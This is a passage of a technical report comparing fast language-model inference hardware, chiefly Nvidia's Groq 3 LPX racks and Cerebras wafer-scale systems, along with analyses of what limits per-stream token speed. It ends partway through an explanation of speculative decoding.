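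The feed-forward weights take a lot of SRAM, but an expert is the same size whether the context is a thousand tokens or a million. The KV cache grows with the context, and on a chip with only SRAM it would soon leave too little room for the weights. In the split design, the GPUs hold the KV cache, so the number of LPUs needed to hold the feed-forward weights depends only on the model.

Batching also helps mainly the feed-forward step, because streams can share weights but not caches. In a model with hundreds of experts, however, each expert may get only a few streams. This suits the LPU, which with one-byte weights needs only about four streams per expert to keep its arithmetic units busy, while an H100 needs about 300.

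A fixed schedule is harder to use with mixture-of-experts models, because the experts each token will need aren't known in advance. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026), a report on an Nvidia talk, mentions that the compiler has to fit this changing work into a static schedule, but gives no details of the method or its overhead.

### What crosses the link

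The weights and the KV cache stay in place, and only the intermediate results travel. For DeepSeek-R1, these are 7,168 numbers in each direction, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and more if the GPUs send a separate copy to each chosen expert. By comparison, a single expert takes up 44 megabytes.

Sending 14 kilobytes over a 400-gigabit Ethernet connection, the kind on each LPX tray, takes about 0.3 microseconds. The fixed delay is probably longer, because data from an LPU must pass through an FPGA (a chip with reprogrammable circuits), which converts it from Groq's format to Ethernet, and then through a network switch to reach the GPU. The FPGA also has to reconcile the LPUs' exact timing with the GPUs' variable timing, so the compiler's schedule cannot cover the whole trip.

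Since the next layer cannot start until the result is back, the delays add up:

added time per token = number of split layers × time for one round trip

Nvidia's product page describes the delay as "near zero" but gives no figure. If a round trip took 5 microseconds, DeepSeek-R1's 61 layers would add 305 microseconds to every token. A single stream without speculative decoding could not exceed about 3,300 tokens per second, even if the chips computed everything instantly. At 10 microseconds, the limit would be about 1,600. Either delay would be tolerable for a service that runs at 400 tokens per second, which has 2,500 microseconds for each token.

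Some models need fewer trips. Nvidia's technical post describes one exchange per "full-attention layer", meaning a layer that uses the entire context. Many newer models also have layers that use only the most recent part of the context and need little cache. The post's wording suggests that the LPUs can handle those layers alone.

Nvidia hides part of the delay by dividing the streams into small groups. While the LPUs run the feed-forward step for one group, the GPUs compute attention for another, and the groups keep swapping. This keeps both kinds of chip busy and raises throughput, but it doesn't make any one stream faster, because each token still needs its own round trips.

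### The claim of 35 times more throughput

Nvidia advertises up to 35 times higher throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models when customers combine the LPX with Vera Rubin, though its product page labels the performance as projected. According to daily.dev's *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, a summary of Nvidia's announcement, the comparison is with the GB200 NVL72, a rack of previous-generation (Blackwell) GPUs, at 400 tokens per second per stream.

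This baseline doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the LPUs, because the newer GPUs also contribute and may account for most of it. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports another Nvidia claim, that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72, a later Blackwell rack, on a coding task with 140,000 tokens of context. StorageReview attributes this figure to the GPU rack that the LPX plugs into. The two claims use different workloads and baselines, so dividing one by the other would not isolate the LPUs' share.

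The chosen speed matters just as much, because GPU throughput falls sharply near the highest per-stream speed. If 400 tokens per second is near the older rack's limit, almost any faster system will beat it by a large factor at that speed. The factor would be far smaller at 50 tokens per second.

According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk, combining LPUs with Vera Rubin raises the highest per-stream speed by up to five times. But the more work the LPUs take over, the less total throughput the system delivers per watt, and GPUs alone remain the most efficient choice when speed doesn't matter. This tradeoff fits with More Than Moore's report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested Groq chips could make up as much as 25 percent of an installation.

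### Independent tests and first customers

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis published the first outside measurement of an LPX system. It used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, all active for every token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the system generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second. That is more than ten times the speed of the Llama 2 demonstrations, but Gemma has less than half as many parameters. With 10,000 tokens of context the speed was 3,382, so the longer context did not slow the system down. Nvidia attributes this to the fixed schedule and to splitting the work over many chips.

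In its own test on coding questions, Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second with the same model.

Nvidia (2026) says the LPX is four times as fast as the nearest alternative, which ServeTheHome takes to be a Cerebras system. StorageReview points out that the comparison is uneven. Artificial Analysis tested the LPX before its release, through a private connection to a system in Nvidia's own data centre, while the competing figures come from public services that may have been handling many other customers at the time.

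The speed also takes a lot of hardware. ServeTheHome reports that one rack outputs 11,000 tokens per second with this model. If that is the total, the 256 chips together serve only about three streams at full speed.

The test also doesn't show how well GPUs and LPUs work together on a very large model. Gemma's weights fit in the SRAM of a single rack, so the LPUs can generate the whole answer without exchanging results with GPUs in every layer. Nvidia's published projection for the split design uses a hypothetical version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, enlarged to two trillion parameters.

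Nvidia promised in March to ship the LPX in the second half of 2026, and it announced full production on August 24. The cloud company Nebius is the first to adopt it and plans to offer it through its existing service for running AI models. Groq's own cloud is to follow. In *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, Jon Peddie Research says the larger test is how the racks perform at production scale, including what they cost to run, which models they support and how busy operators can keep them.

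Nvidia has since also proposed using the racks to check what AI agents are about to do. A model that reviews each action must respond quickly, or the agent has to wait. At a conference in Washington on December 1, Nvidia said the LPX can run such safety models up to 20 times faster than existing systems, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Introduces Groq 3 LPX, Highlights OpenShell for AI-Agent Security*. The security company CrowdStrike is evaluating the LPX for this purpose.

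## Cerebras: one processor the size of a wafer

Groq spreads a model over hundreds of small chips and plans the traffic between them cycle by cycle. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, so most of the data that would cross cables between chips in a Groq rack stays on one piece of silicon.

### How a wafer becomes one chip

A lithography machine prints the same rectangular pattern repeatedly until the wafer is full. Designers normally keep wiring out of the scribe lines, the narrow strips between patterns where a saw later separates the chips. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras runs wires across the scribe lines to join 84 of these patterns, in a grid of 12 by 7, into a single processor. The finished WSE-3 is a square 21.5 centimetres on each side.

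In the 1980s, the mainframe pioneer Gene Amdahl co-founded Trilogy Systems, a $200 million attempt to build wafer-scale chips. Its failure has been attributed to weak demand and low yield (too few of the wafers worked).

The obvious problem with a wafer-sized processor is yield. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, which describes the first generation, notes that Cerebras never gets a wafer without defects. If a manufacturer cuts a wafer into chips, each defect damages only one chip, but an uncut wafer keeps all its defects. Cerebras uses the same solution as memory chip makers, who build in spare parts to replace faulty ones.

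A Cerebras wafer has spare cores, and each core is tiny. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) gives an example using a reported rate of 0.001 defects per square millimetre for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. At that rate, a WSE-3 would have about 46 defects. If each one disabled a core of 0.05 square millimetres, the wafer would lose about 2 square millimetres. A wafer of 72 H100-sized chips would have 59 defects, each disabling a core of about 6 square millimetres, for a total loss of 361 square millimetres.

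Cerebras emphasises that the GPUs lose 164 times as much silicon, but that loss of 361 square millimetres is only 0.6 percent of their area. Nvidia also disables faulty cores, and sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 cores active. The comparison does show that a defect need not ruin a wafer-scale chip.

The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active. The remaining 70,000 are far more than the 46 expected defects would require. One likely reason is that a spare can only replace a nearby core, so Cerebras has to spread spares across the whole wafer. Defects can also occur in clusters.

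Cerebras connects the spare cores with redundant wiring that bypasses the faulty ones. Xie and colleagues report that it orders custom masks (the stencils for printing a chip) for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers. This raises the cost, but nearly every wafer that TSMC delivers ends up in a working machine.

### Power and heat

A CS-3, the computer built around one WSE-3, feeds about 25 kilowatts into the wafer. The wafer runs at roughly 1 volt, so the current is about 25,000 amperes. Cerebras delivers this current through the circuit board behind the wafer, using 84 power converters, one for each field.

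All this power turns into heat, about 50 watts per square centimetre. As the silicon and the circuit board warm, they expand at different rates, and over 21.5 centimetres the difference is large enough to crack an ordinary chip package. Cerebras therefore puts a flexible connector between the wafer and the board. It presses a water-cooled copper plate against the other side of the wafer, and the plate is polished so that the two surfaces can slide.

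Cooling a CS-3 takes about 100 litres of water per minute, nearly three times as much per kilowatt as the reference design for Nvidia's racks. The water has to be at about 21 degrees Celsius, while Nvidia's NVL72 racks accept water at up to 45 degrees. Data centres can often cool water to 45 degrees with outside air alone, but Cerebras' site in Oklahoma has a large chiller plant.

### A matrix product on a grid of cores

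The cores form a mesh in which each core connects directly only to its neighbours. On the WSE-2, the previous wafer, a core can pass 32 bits to a neighbour in one clock cycle. A message to the far side of the wafer may have to pass through up to 1,000 cores. Software for a wafer therefore has to control where each number is stored as well as when it moves.

WaferLLM, the system by He and colleagues, handles the main operation in decoding, multiplying a stream's numbers by a table of weights, as follows:

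1. Before any text is generated, the software cuts the table into a grid of tiles and gives each core one tile to keep.
2. It cuts the input into pieces and copies each piece to all the cores in one row.
3. Each core multiplies its tile by its piece of the input.
4. The cores in each column add up their partial results, which gives one piece of the output.

Suppose the table has 8,000 by 8,000 weights and the software uses 400 by 400 cores. Each tile then has 20 by 20 weights, and a core can multiply them in at most 400 clock cycles. Adding the partial results can easily take longer. If each core adds its result to a running total and passes the total on, as in Cerebras' standard code, a column needs a chain of 400 additions.

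WaferLLM shortens the chain by adding in stages. Small groups of cores first compute their own totals, all at the same time, and the software then combines the group totals. With N cores in a column and K stages:

longest chain of additions ≈ K × N^(1/K)

With two stages and 400 cores, the chain has about 40 additions instead of 400. He and colleagues found that this made the whole multiplication 2.5 to 3 times as fast. More stages would shorten the chain further, but each core can handle only a few communication routes. He and colleagues also arrange the next table of weights so that the output is already on the cores that need it, which avoids sending data across the wafer to rearrange it.

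GPU software adds each new token's keys and values to the end of the KV cache. On the mesh, the end of the cache is a single row of cores, whose memory soon fills up. With this method, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters ran out of room after generating 382 tokens. WaferLLM instead moves older entries up one row when necessary, which spreads the cache evenly and raised the limit to about 137,500 tokens.

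The layout greatly affects speed. Running the same Llama model, the WSE-2 generated 2,700 tokens per second with WaferLLM and about 15 with the approach used by Ladder, a compiler that treats all memory as one shared pool.

### WaferLLM against GPUs

He et al. compared the WSE-2 with Nvidia's A100, a GPU also made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated a single stream of text, one A100 produced 78 tokens per second, eight produced 260, and sixteen produced only 164, because the sixteen were split between two servers and had to communicate over a slower network. The wafer was about ten times as fast as the eight GPUs, the fastest GPU setup. It used less than half as much energy per token as the eight GPUs, but slightly more than one GPU.

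The advantage was much larger for a single multiplication. With a table of about 32,000 by 32,000 weights, the wafer took 2 microseconds and the A100 took 1,231, a factor of 606. According to He and colleagues, the wafer was also 16 times as energy-efficient at this kind of operation. The speedup was still far below the 7,000-fold difference in the two chips' memory bandwidth. He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to communication across the wafer, idle cores near its edges, and cores that cannot fully overlap reading with arithmetic.

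Most of the wafer's bandwidth goes unused when it runs a whole model. At 16 bits per weight, the Llama model takes up 16 gigabytes, so reading it 2,700 times per second requires 43 terabytes per second, about 0.2 percent of the wafer's 22 petabytes per second. Each core has only 48 kilobytes of memory, so WaferLLM puts successive layers on different regions of the wafer, and a single stream keeps only one region busy at a time. The WaferLLM paper estimates that this alone cuts utilisation by a factor of five.

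Larger regions do not solve the problem. When He and colleagues enlarged the region from 420 by 420 cores to 660 by 660, speed fell from 2,700 to 2,243 tokens per second because partial results had farther to travel. They expect that cores with more memory and faster arithmetic could raise the speed above 10,000 tokens per second.

The researchers' result for a larger model, 840 tokens per second for Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters, is an extrapolation. The model does not fit on a WSE-2, so they ran some of its layers and scaled up the time. The estimate leaves out the delay of sending data between wafers.

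### Why so little data can leave the wafer

A CS-3 has twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet connections, which together carry 150 gigabytes per second. A single Blackwell GPU can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs. At 150 gigabytes per second, filling the wafer's 44 gigabytes of SRAM takes 0.3 seconds, while the cores can read all of it in about 2 microseconds.

Xie and colleagues trace this limit to the wafer's 84 identical fields. Fast links need special transmitter and receiver circuits, which must be at the edge of the chip to connect to the outside. Designers can put them there on an ordinary chip, but every field on the wafer must have the same pattern, or the wires across the scribe lines would not match up. If Cerebras added link circuits to one field, they would appear in all 84, including the 50 interior fields, where they would have nothing to connect to.

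Those unused circuits would waste silicon and leave holes in the mesh that messages would have to go around, because each takes up 1 to 3 square millimetres and needs some distance from the cores to avoid electrical interference. Printing a different pattern on the outer fields would mean changing masks partway through a wafer, which Xie and colleagues consider unworkable.

Cerebras is working with Ranovus on a second wafer that would sit on top of the first and send data out as light from its whole surface instead of from the edge. Xie and colleagues doubt that this will be easy, because optical parts are sensitive to heat and would be pressed against a very hot chip. Cerebras says that language models don't need the extra bandwidth and that the project is for scientific computing.

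### Passing a stream from wafer to wafer

Streaming weights in from outside is too slow for a model that doesn't fit on one wafer, because each refill would take 0.3 seconds. Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across wafers, would also be slow. The delay through a CS-3 cluster's network switches is 5 microseconds. If each exchange between wafers took that long, and the wafers exchanged results twice in each of DeepSeek-R1's 61 layers, waiting would add about 610 microseconds to every pass.

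Cerebras instead uses pipeline parallelism, putting the first few layers on one wafer, the next few on another, and so on. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) explains that mainly activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, move between wafers. DeepSeek-R1's 14 kilobytes per token take 0.1 microseconds to send at 150 gigabytes per second, so nearly all of each transfer's delay is the fixed 5 microseconds. A pass through 20 wafers needs 19 transfers, which add about 95 microseconds, less than a sixth of the delay with tensor parallelism.

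Pipelining also suits mixture-of-experts models. All the experts in a layer can sit on the same wafer, so the heavy traffic between the router and the experts stays on that wafer. At 4 bits per weight, the experts in one layer of DeepSeek-R1 occupy 5.7 gigabytes, so several complete layers fit on one wafer.

The drawback is that a lone stream uses only one wafer at a time. To keep 20 wafers busy, an operator needs at least 20 streams, or groups of streams, at different stages of the model. In VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), James Wang, Cerebras' director of product marketing, compares the streams to people queuing for bagels. Each stream moves through the wafers so quickly that its user doesn't notice the others.

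But each of those streams needs its own KV cache, and the caches share each wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory with the weights. Xie and colleagues object that running many streams defeats the purpose of the wafer, which is to run small batches very fast. The objection is mostly about cost. A laboratory could run a single agent on 20 wafers at full speed, but 19 of them would be idle at any moment.

### Measured speeds

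OpenAI's first model on Cerebras hardware was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model released in February 2026. Xie and colleagues give its speed as up to 2,000 tokens per second, and Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* (2026) gives it as more than 1,000. Spark is a separate model from GPT-5.3-Codex, not a faster version of it. According to Xie and colleagues, it has the same design as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters, and was trained on the output of GPT-5.3-Codex, which they estimate is more than ten times its size.

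The best independent measurement is for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On May 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 981 output tokens per second on a private connection to Cerebras' service. Cerebras (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU service, or about 146 tokens per second, and 23 times the median, or about 43.

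The system stored the weights at 4 bits each and used speculative decoding, so some of the speed came from software that GPU services can use too. The private connection may also have been less busy than a public service, as in Nvidia's test of its Groq racks.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced on August 13 that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, runs on Cerebras wafers at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times the speed of its standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis measured the ordinary version at 68, which makes 750 about 11 times as fast. The 750 figure is OpenAI's own, and only selected customers had access to the preview.

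Cerebras has since run a newer and larger model, Kimi K3, which has about three trillion parameters. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026) reports that Cerebras described in October how it runs the model at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second on 59 of its newest wafers. SnipVote publishes AI-written summaries, so this is weaker evidence than the measurement for Kimi K2.6.

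In August, Xie and colleagues gave a speed of 2,000 tokens per second for the largest models on the CS-3. The published speeds for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less than half of that, so 750 to 1,000 tokens per second is the safer assumption for a model of this size on that system.

### From small models to a trillion parameters

Until spring 2026, many people thought that wafers were good only for small and medium-sized models. On May 13, Xie and colleagues wrote that Cerebras could serve only relatively small models economically, at least judging by its public offerings. The largest model in regular service on its cloud was gpt-oss-120b, and the largest in preview had 355 billion parameters. Cerebras had dropped the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 from its cloud and had never offered DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 there.

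Cerebras announced its Kimi K2.6 service six days later, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed in August. Both models came out on the same generation of hardware, the WSE-3.

Newer models also have much smaller KV caches, which leaves more SRAM for weights and for other streams. Xie and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, could run on a setup similar to the one for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights, which take a quarter of the space of 16-bit weights. Cerebras' software also improved. The company started its inference service in 2024 with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and Wang told VentureBeat that Cerebras could not have launched a model like Kimi K2.6 then.

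Customers had also become willing to pay for speed, and this may have mattered most. VentureBeat reports that running Kimi K2.6 takes about 20 CS-3 systems, and Wang acknowledged that doing so keeps Cerebras from offering several other large models at the same time. Cerebras offered it only to business customers, partly because a single user of a public service could occupy the whole cluster.

The sceptics were therefore wrong about what wafers can run, but right about cost. Xie and colleagues also predicted that a model with more than a trillion parameters and a million-token context would run at less than 1,000 tokens per second. The measurement for Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol are both consistent with this prediction.

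Long contexts remain a weakness. In May, Cerebras' public services accepted at most 128,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and almost half were longer than that. In August, they expected OpenAI to save memory by running GPT-5.6 Sol on the wafers with a limit of 256,000 tokens instead of the model's full million.

### The CS-4

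In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4, a rack with three WSE-3 Turbo wafers, a faster version of the WSE-3. Each wafer receives nearly twice the power of a WSE-3. To deliver this power with little loss, Cerebras places the last power converters about half a millimetre from the wafer. Xie and colleagues estimate that the rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts.

Each wafer sits in a removable unit, which Cerebras calls a backpack, with its own cooling and network connections. Technicians can install the power equipment first and attach the wafers on site. Cerebras says this cuts deployment from days to hours.

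Bandwidth off the wafer also doubled to 300 gigabytes per second, and the delay through network switches fell from 5 microseconds to 3. Wafers can now also connect directly, without a switch, with a delay of as little as 2 microseconds. Xie and colleagues call this a modest gain and still consider pipelining the only practical way to split a model.

Cerebras claims up to twice the speed of the CS-3, and more than 1,000 tokens per second for models with over 10 trillion parameters. It extrapolated the second figure from its own tests, but the figure is not implausible. At 4 bits per weight, a 10-trillion-parameter model needs at least 114 wafers just to hold its weights. At 2 microseconds per transfer, moving data between wafers would take about 230 of the 1,000 microseconds available per token at that speed. At the CS-3's 5 microseconds per transfer, it would take more than half of them.

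Cerebras also claims up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, which is harder to explain. Xie and colleagues point out that doubling the speed for nearly twice the power improves efficiency only slightly at best. Cerebras bases its claim on internal tests and projections for what it calls the "CS-4 solution", so much of the gain may come from leaving prefill to other chips.

Cerebras planned the first shipments for the third quarter of 2026. According to The Next Web, the company disclosed no prices or customer agreements for the CS-4 at launch. For the CS-5, due in 2027, Cerebras is aiming for up to 5,000 tokens per second on the largest models and up to 10,000 on smaller ones such as Gemma 4 31B.

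### Leaving the prompt to other chips

Wafers are poorly suited to prefill, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. When He and colleagues multiplied two large matrices, as in prefill, the WSE-2 was only about eight times as fast as one A100 and used more than three times as much energy. Using a wafer to process prompts also takes it away from generating answers.

Cerebras therefore now pairs its wafers with other companies' chips. The other chip processes the prompt and the wafers generate the whole answer, so the only large transfer is the KV cache, which is sent once per prompt. The simplest way of using Nvidia's Groq racks divides the work the same way.

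The transfer time depends on the model. For 100,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's cache would be 16 gigabytes and would take about 55 milliseconds to send through one CS-4 wafer's links. In a pipeline, each wafer needs only the part of the cache for its own layers, so several wafers can receive their parts at the same time. The transfer delays the first token but does not slow the ones after it.

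The pairing with AMD is the furthest along. AMD announced that Cerebras would install Helios, AMD's rack of GPUs, in Cerebras data centres. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reported on November 17 that a system with AMD GPUs for prefill was in production. Cerebras says the system delivers five times as many tokens per megawatt as before without slowing individual streams, though no outside test has confirmed the figure. That improvement would let the same wafers serve many more fast agents.

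Cerebras also names Amazon's Trainium chips as a partner for prefill. Xie and colleagues think Cerebras designed the CS-4's replaceable network module largely for Amazon, so that the wafers can use Amazon's own networking hardware. Gimlet, a cloud company that combines several kinds of chips, plans 100 megawatts of Cerebras capacity alongside GPUs and aims for up to 3,000 tokens per second, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*. Nvidia sells the competing Groq racks, but it has also announced a multiyear collaboration with Cerebras to combine its GPUs and software with the wafers.

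One disadvantage of splitting the work is that the buyer must decide in advance how much hardware to get for each phase. Xie and colleagues point out that the right ratio keeps changing. Reasoning models increased decoding, and agents then reduced prefill because they often reuse a cache from an earlier step. An operator with only GPUs can reassign them between phases, but wafers are expensive and inefficient at anything except decoding.

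## What limits speed once memory is fast enough, and how close GPUs can come

A WSE-3 reads its memory more than 6,000 times as fast as an H100, yet Cerebras' wafers generate text only about ten times as fast as ordinary GPU services. At launch, Cerebras' inference service generated 1,800 tokens per second with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 450 with the 70-billion-parameter version (Willison, 2024, *Cerebras Inference*). At 16 bits per weight, a wafer could in theory read the smaller model in 0.76 microseconds, but each token took 556 microseconds, so little of that time went to reading weights. The larger model has nearly nine times as many weights but took only four times as long per token.

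Faster memory shortens only the part of each pass spent reading from memory. If reading takes 90 percent of the time, even infinitely fast memory makes the stream only ten times as fast. This limit follows from Amdahl's law.

### Where 1.3 milliseconds go

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras wafers, or 1,333 microseconds per token. OpenAI has not published the model's design, so the estimate below uses the earlier example of a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The estimate assumes that this example model runs on 20 CS-3 systems, has 61 layers, and uses the same kind of attention as DeepSeek-V3.

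In *Inference economics of language models*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) counts four matrix multiplications in each layer that must run in order. One prepares the attention step, one processes its result, and two make up the feed-forward step. A model with 61 layers therefore needs 244 multiplications per token, which allows 5.5 microseconds for each if nothing else takes time. He et al. measured 2 microseconds for one large multiplication on the previous wafer.

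Attention over a long context adds a lot of arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its KV cache, which saves memory but requires more operations. With 100,000 tokens of context, the equations of Davies and colleagues give 1.8 trillion operations per token, nearly 30 times as many as the weights require. Each of the 20 wafers holds about three layers, and the stream's token passes through only one layer at a time. If a layer occupies a third of the wafer, it can use about 5.2 of the wafer's 15.6 petaFLOPS.

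| Part of a token's time | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the weights | 61 layers × 4 × 2 µs | 488 µs |
| Attention over 100,000 tokens | 1.8 trillion operations ÷ 5.2 petaFLOPS | 346 µs |
| Hops between wafers | 19 × 5 µs | 95 µs |
| Everything else | remainder | 404 µs |
| Total | 1 second ÷ 750 | 1,333 µs |

The last part includes choosing the experts, picking the token and any software overhead. The estimate is rough because the 2 microseconds come from an older wafer and a different table of weights. But reading the active weights, which the first row includes, would take only about 2 of the 1,333 microseconds, so doubling the memory bandwidth would hardly change the speed. A shorter context could save hundreds of microseconds.

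### Nvidia's study of the limits

Davies and colleagues calculate how fast future hardware could run a single stream. Their model, LIMINAL, uses the formula given earlier for the time per pass. They assume the chips combine their results three times per layer. Each combination takes 0.2 microseconds with fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds with more.

They compare five designs, which are generic versions of existing or expected chips:

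| Design | Memory bandwidth | Memory per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Current HBM | 4 TB/s | 96 GB |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 192 GB |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | 30 TB/s | 36 GB |
| SRAM only | 117 TB/s | 0.5 GB |
| Wafer-scale SRAM | 2,250 TB/s | 11 GB |

The wafer-scale design is a hypothetical chip with about a ninth of the WSE-3's bandwidth. It joins 25 smaller pieces of silicon, which can combine their results in as little as 0.8 microseconds.

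With 128 chips of the first design and 4,000 tokens of context, LIMINAL gives 2,100 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, 776 for Llama 3 405B and 661 for DeepSeek-V3. With 128,000 tokens of context, stacked DRAM and the two SRAM designs reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for the models that fit. Doubling or quadrupling bandwidth helps a lot, but after that communication delay takes up most of the time.

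The 405-billion-parameter Llama model has 126 layers, so its chips must combine results 378 times per token. Multiplying this by the delay gives the highest possible speed if reading and arithmetic took no time at all:

| Delay per combination | Waiting time per token | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 µs | 3,780 µs | 265 tokens/s |
| 2.5 µs | 945 µs | 1,058 tokens/s |
| 1 µs | 378 µs | 2,646 tokens/s |
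| 0.2 µs | 76 µs | 13,228 tokens/s |

Davies and colleagues conclude that faster memory is of little use unless chips can synchronize in around one microsecond. With current HBM, however, they find that 128 chips that synchronize slowly still beat eight that synchronize quickly, because the larger group has 16 times the memory bandwidth.

They think future hardware could easily reach 2,000 tokens per second, but not 10,000. At 10,000, each token has 100 microseconds. Even if reading and arithmetic took no time, that would leave only 0.26 microseconds for each of the 378 combinations. They expect such speeds to require smaller models, shorter contexts or ways of generating several tokens in parallel.

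LIMINAL's delay estimates are optimistic. They leave out software overhead, and the 1.5-microsecond figure comes from other kinds of hardware with very fast links. In Erdil's model, combining results with Nvidia's standard software takes at least 6.8 microseconds.

LIMINAL, however, underestimates the speed of mixture-of-experts models. It assumes that the chips read all of DeepSeek-V3's weights in every pass, although a single stream uses only a few experts. Reading all the weights takes about 1.2 of the 1.5 milliseconds per token on the 128 chips. Reading only the active weights would take less than a tenth as long. The study's claim that no hardware with current HBM can reach 1,000 tokens per second on DeepSeek-V3 depends on this assumption.

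### Buying speed with idle chips

In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt worked out how much faster a model could run if operators accepted poorer use of their GPUs. The derivation starts by cutting each table of weights into square blocks of m by m numbers, with one block per GPU. For a batch of b streams and two bytes per number, each GPU then has the following work:

operations = 2 × m² × b

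bytes read and written in memory = 2 × m² + 4 × m × b

bytes exchanged with other GPUs = 4 × m × b

With large enough blocks and batches, the arithmetic takes as long as moving the data, and the GPU is fully busy. Now divide both m and b by a factor k. The operations fall by k³, but the bytes fall only by k². Moving the bytes now takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets the pace:

new time = old time ÷ k²

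new utilization = old utilization ÷ k

Cutting utilization by a factor of k makes each stream k² times as fast. The operator needs k² times as many GPUs, which finish a pass in 1/k² of the time but serve only 1/k as many streams, so each token costs k times as much. On paper this is a very good deal, since running at half the utilization doubles the price per token but quadruples the speed of each stream.

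Steinhardt acknowledged that the rule fails once delays take up much of the time. Steinhardt estimated that each multiplication takes 4 to 5 microseconds on A100 GPUs, of which about 1.5 are delay. A model with 160 multiplications in a row would then need 0.7 milliseconds per token, or about 1,400 tokens per second. Under the rule, cutting utilization to a tenth would reduce the time per token to 7 microseconds, but the 160 delays alone add up to 240 microseconds.

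Later hardware has not followed the rule. If the network is fast enough, the derivation gives a time at full utilization of

time per multiplication = 54 × (compute rate)² ÷ (memory bandwidth)³

This comes to about 0.7 microseconds for the A100. The H100 has about three times the compute rate but less than twice the bandwidth, so it would need 1.5 microseconds. Faster arithmetic increases the time because the chip needs larger blocks and batches to stay busy.

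Steinhardt's rule also greatly underestimated how much throughput GPUs lose at higher speeds. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports results from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. In one GPU setup, raising per-stream speed tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the throughput of each GPU from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, a factor of 30 rather than the roughly three that the rule predicts.

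### The best number of GPUs

Erdil starts from the same puzzle and adds the delays to the calculation. In a simple version, the GPUs split every layer between them, and the time per token is:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√GPUs − 1) + weights ÷ (GPUs × memory bandwidth)

As the number of GPUs grows, combining results takes longer because more of them take part in each exchange, while reading from memory takes less time. At some number of GPUs the total time is lowest, and adding more makes the stream slower. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, the best number is 26 H100s, which gives 234 tokens per second. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it is 11, which gives 966 tokens per second.

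At the best number of GPUs, the time per token is inversely proportional to the cube root of the memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth shortens it by about 20 percent, while halving the communication delay shortens it by 37 percent. Groq's first chip had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, which by this rule would alone make it about 2.9 times as fast. Erdil found that Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia GPUs in 2024. The rule does not apply directly to a wafer, because it assumes that many chips share each layer.

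Erdil's full model uses more realistic delays of at least 6.8 microseconds to combine results and about 4 microseconds to start each step of the computation on the GPU. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers and goes through both delays 320 times per token, which takes about 3.5 milliseconds. Even with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, the highest speed is 189 tokens per second. Steinhardt's estimate for a model with the same number of layers, on older GPUs, was about seven times as high.

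Smaller batches also increase speed, because the GPUs exchange less data and, in a mixture-of-experts model, read the weights of fewer experts. For DeepSeek-V3, Erdil calculates a maximum of 215 tokens per second with a single stream, and 116 per stream in a cheaper setup with 247 streams. By this estimate, going from a well-filled batch to a single stream less than doubles the speed.

### Speculative decoding

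All the delays so far occur once per pass, so getting several tokens out of each pass makes the whole system faster. Speculative decoding does this in four steps:

1. A small model writes the next few tokens, one at a time.
2. The main model processes all of them in one pass, which gives its own probability for each.
3. The software goes through the guesses in order. It accepts a guess with probability min(1, p ÷ q), where p is the main model's probability for that token and q is the small model's.
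4. At the first rejection, it discards that guess and all later ones and draws a replacement from a corrected set of probabilities. The small model then continues from there.

The acceptance rule gives each possible text the same probability as if the main model had generated it alone, so the method does not lower quality. Checking several tokens takes barely longer than generating one when a chip spends most of the pass reading weights or waiting.

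If the small model guesses γ tokens and the main model accepts each with probability α, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as:

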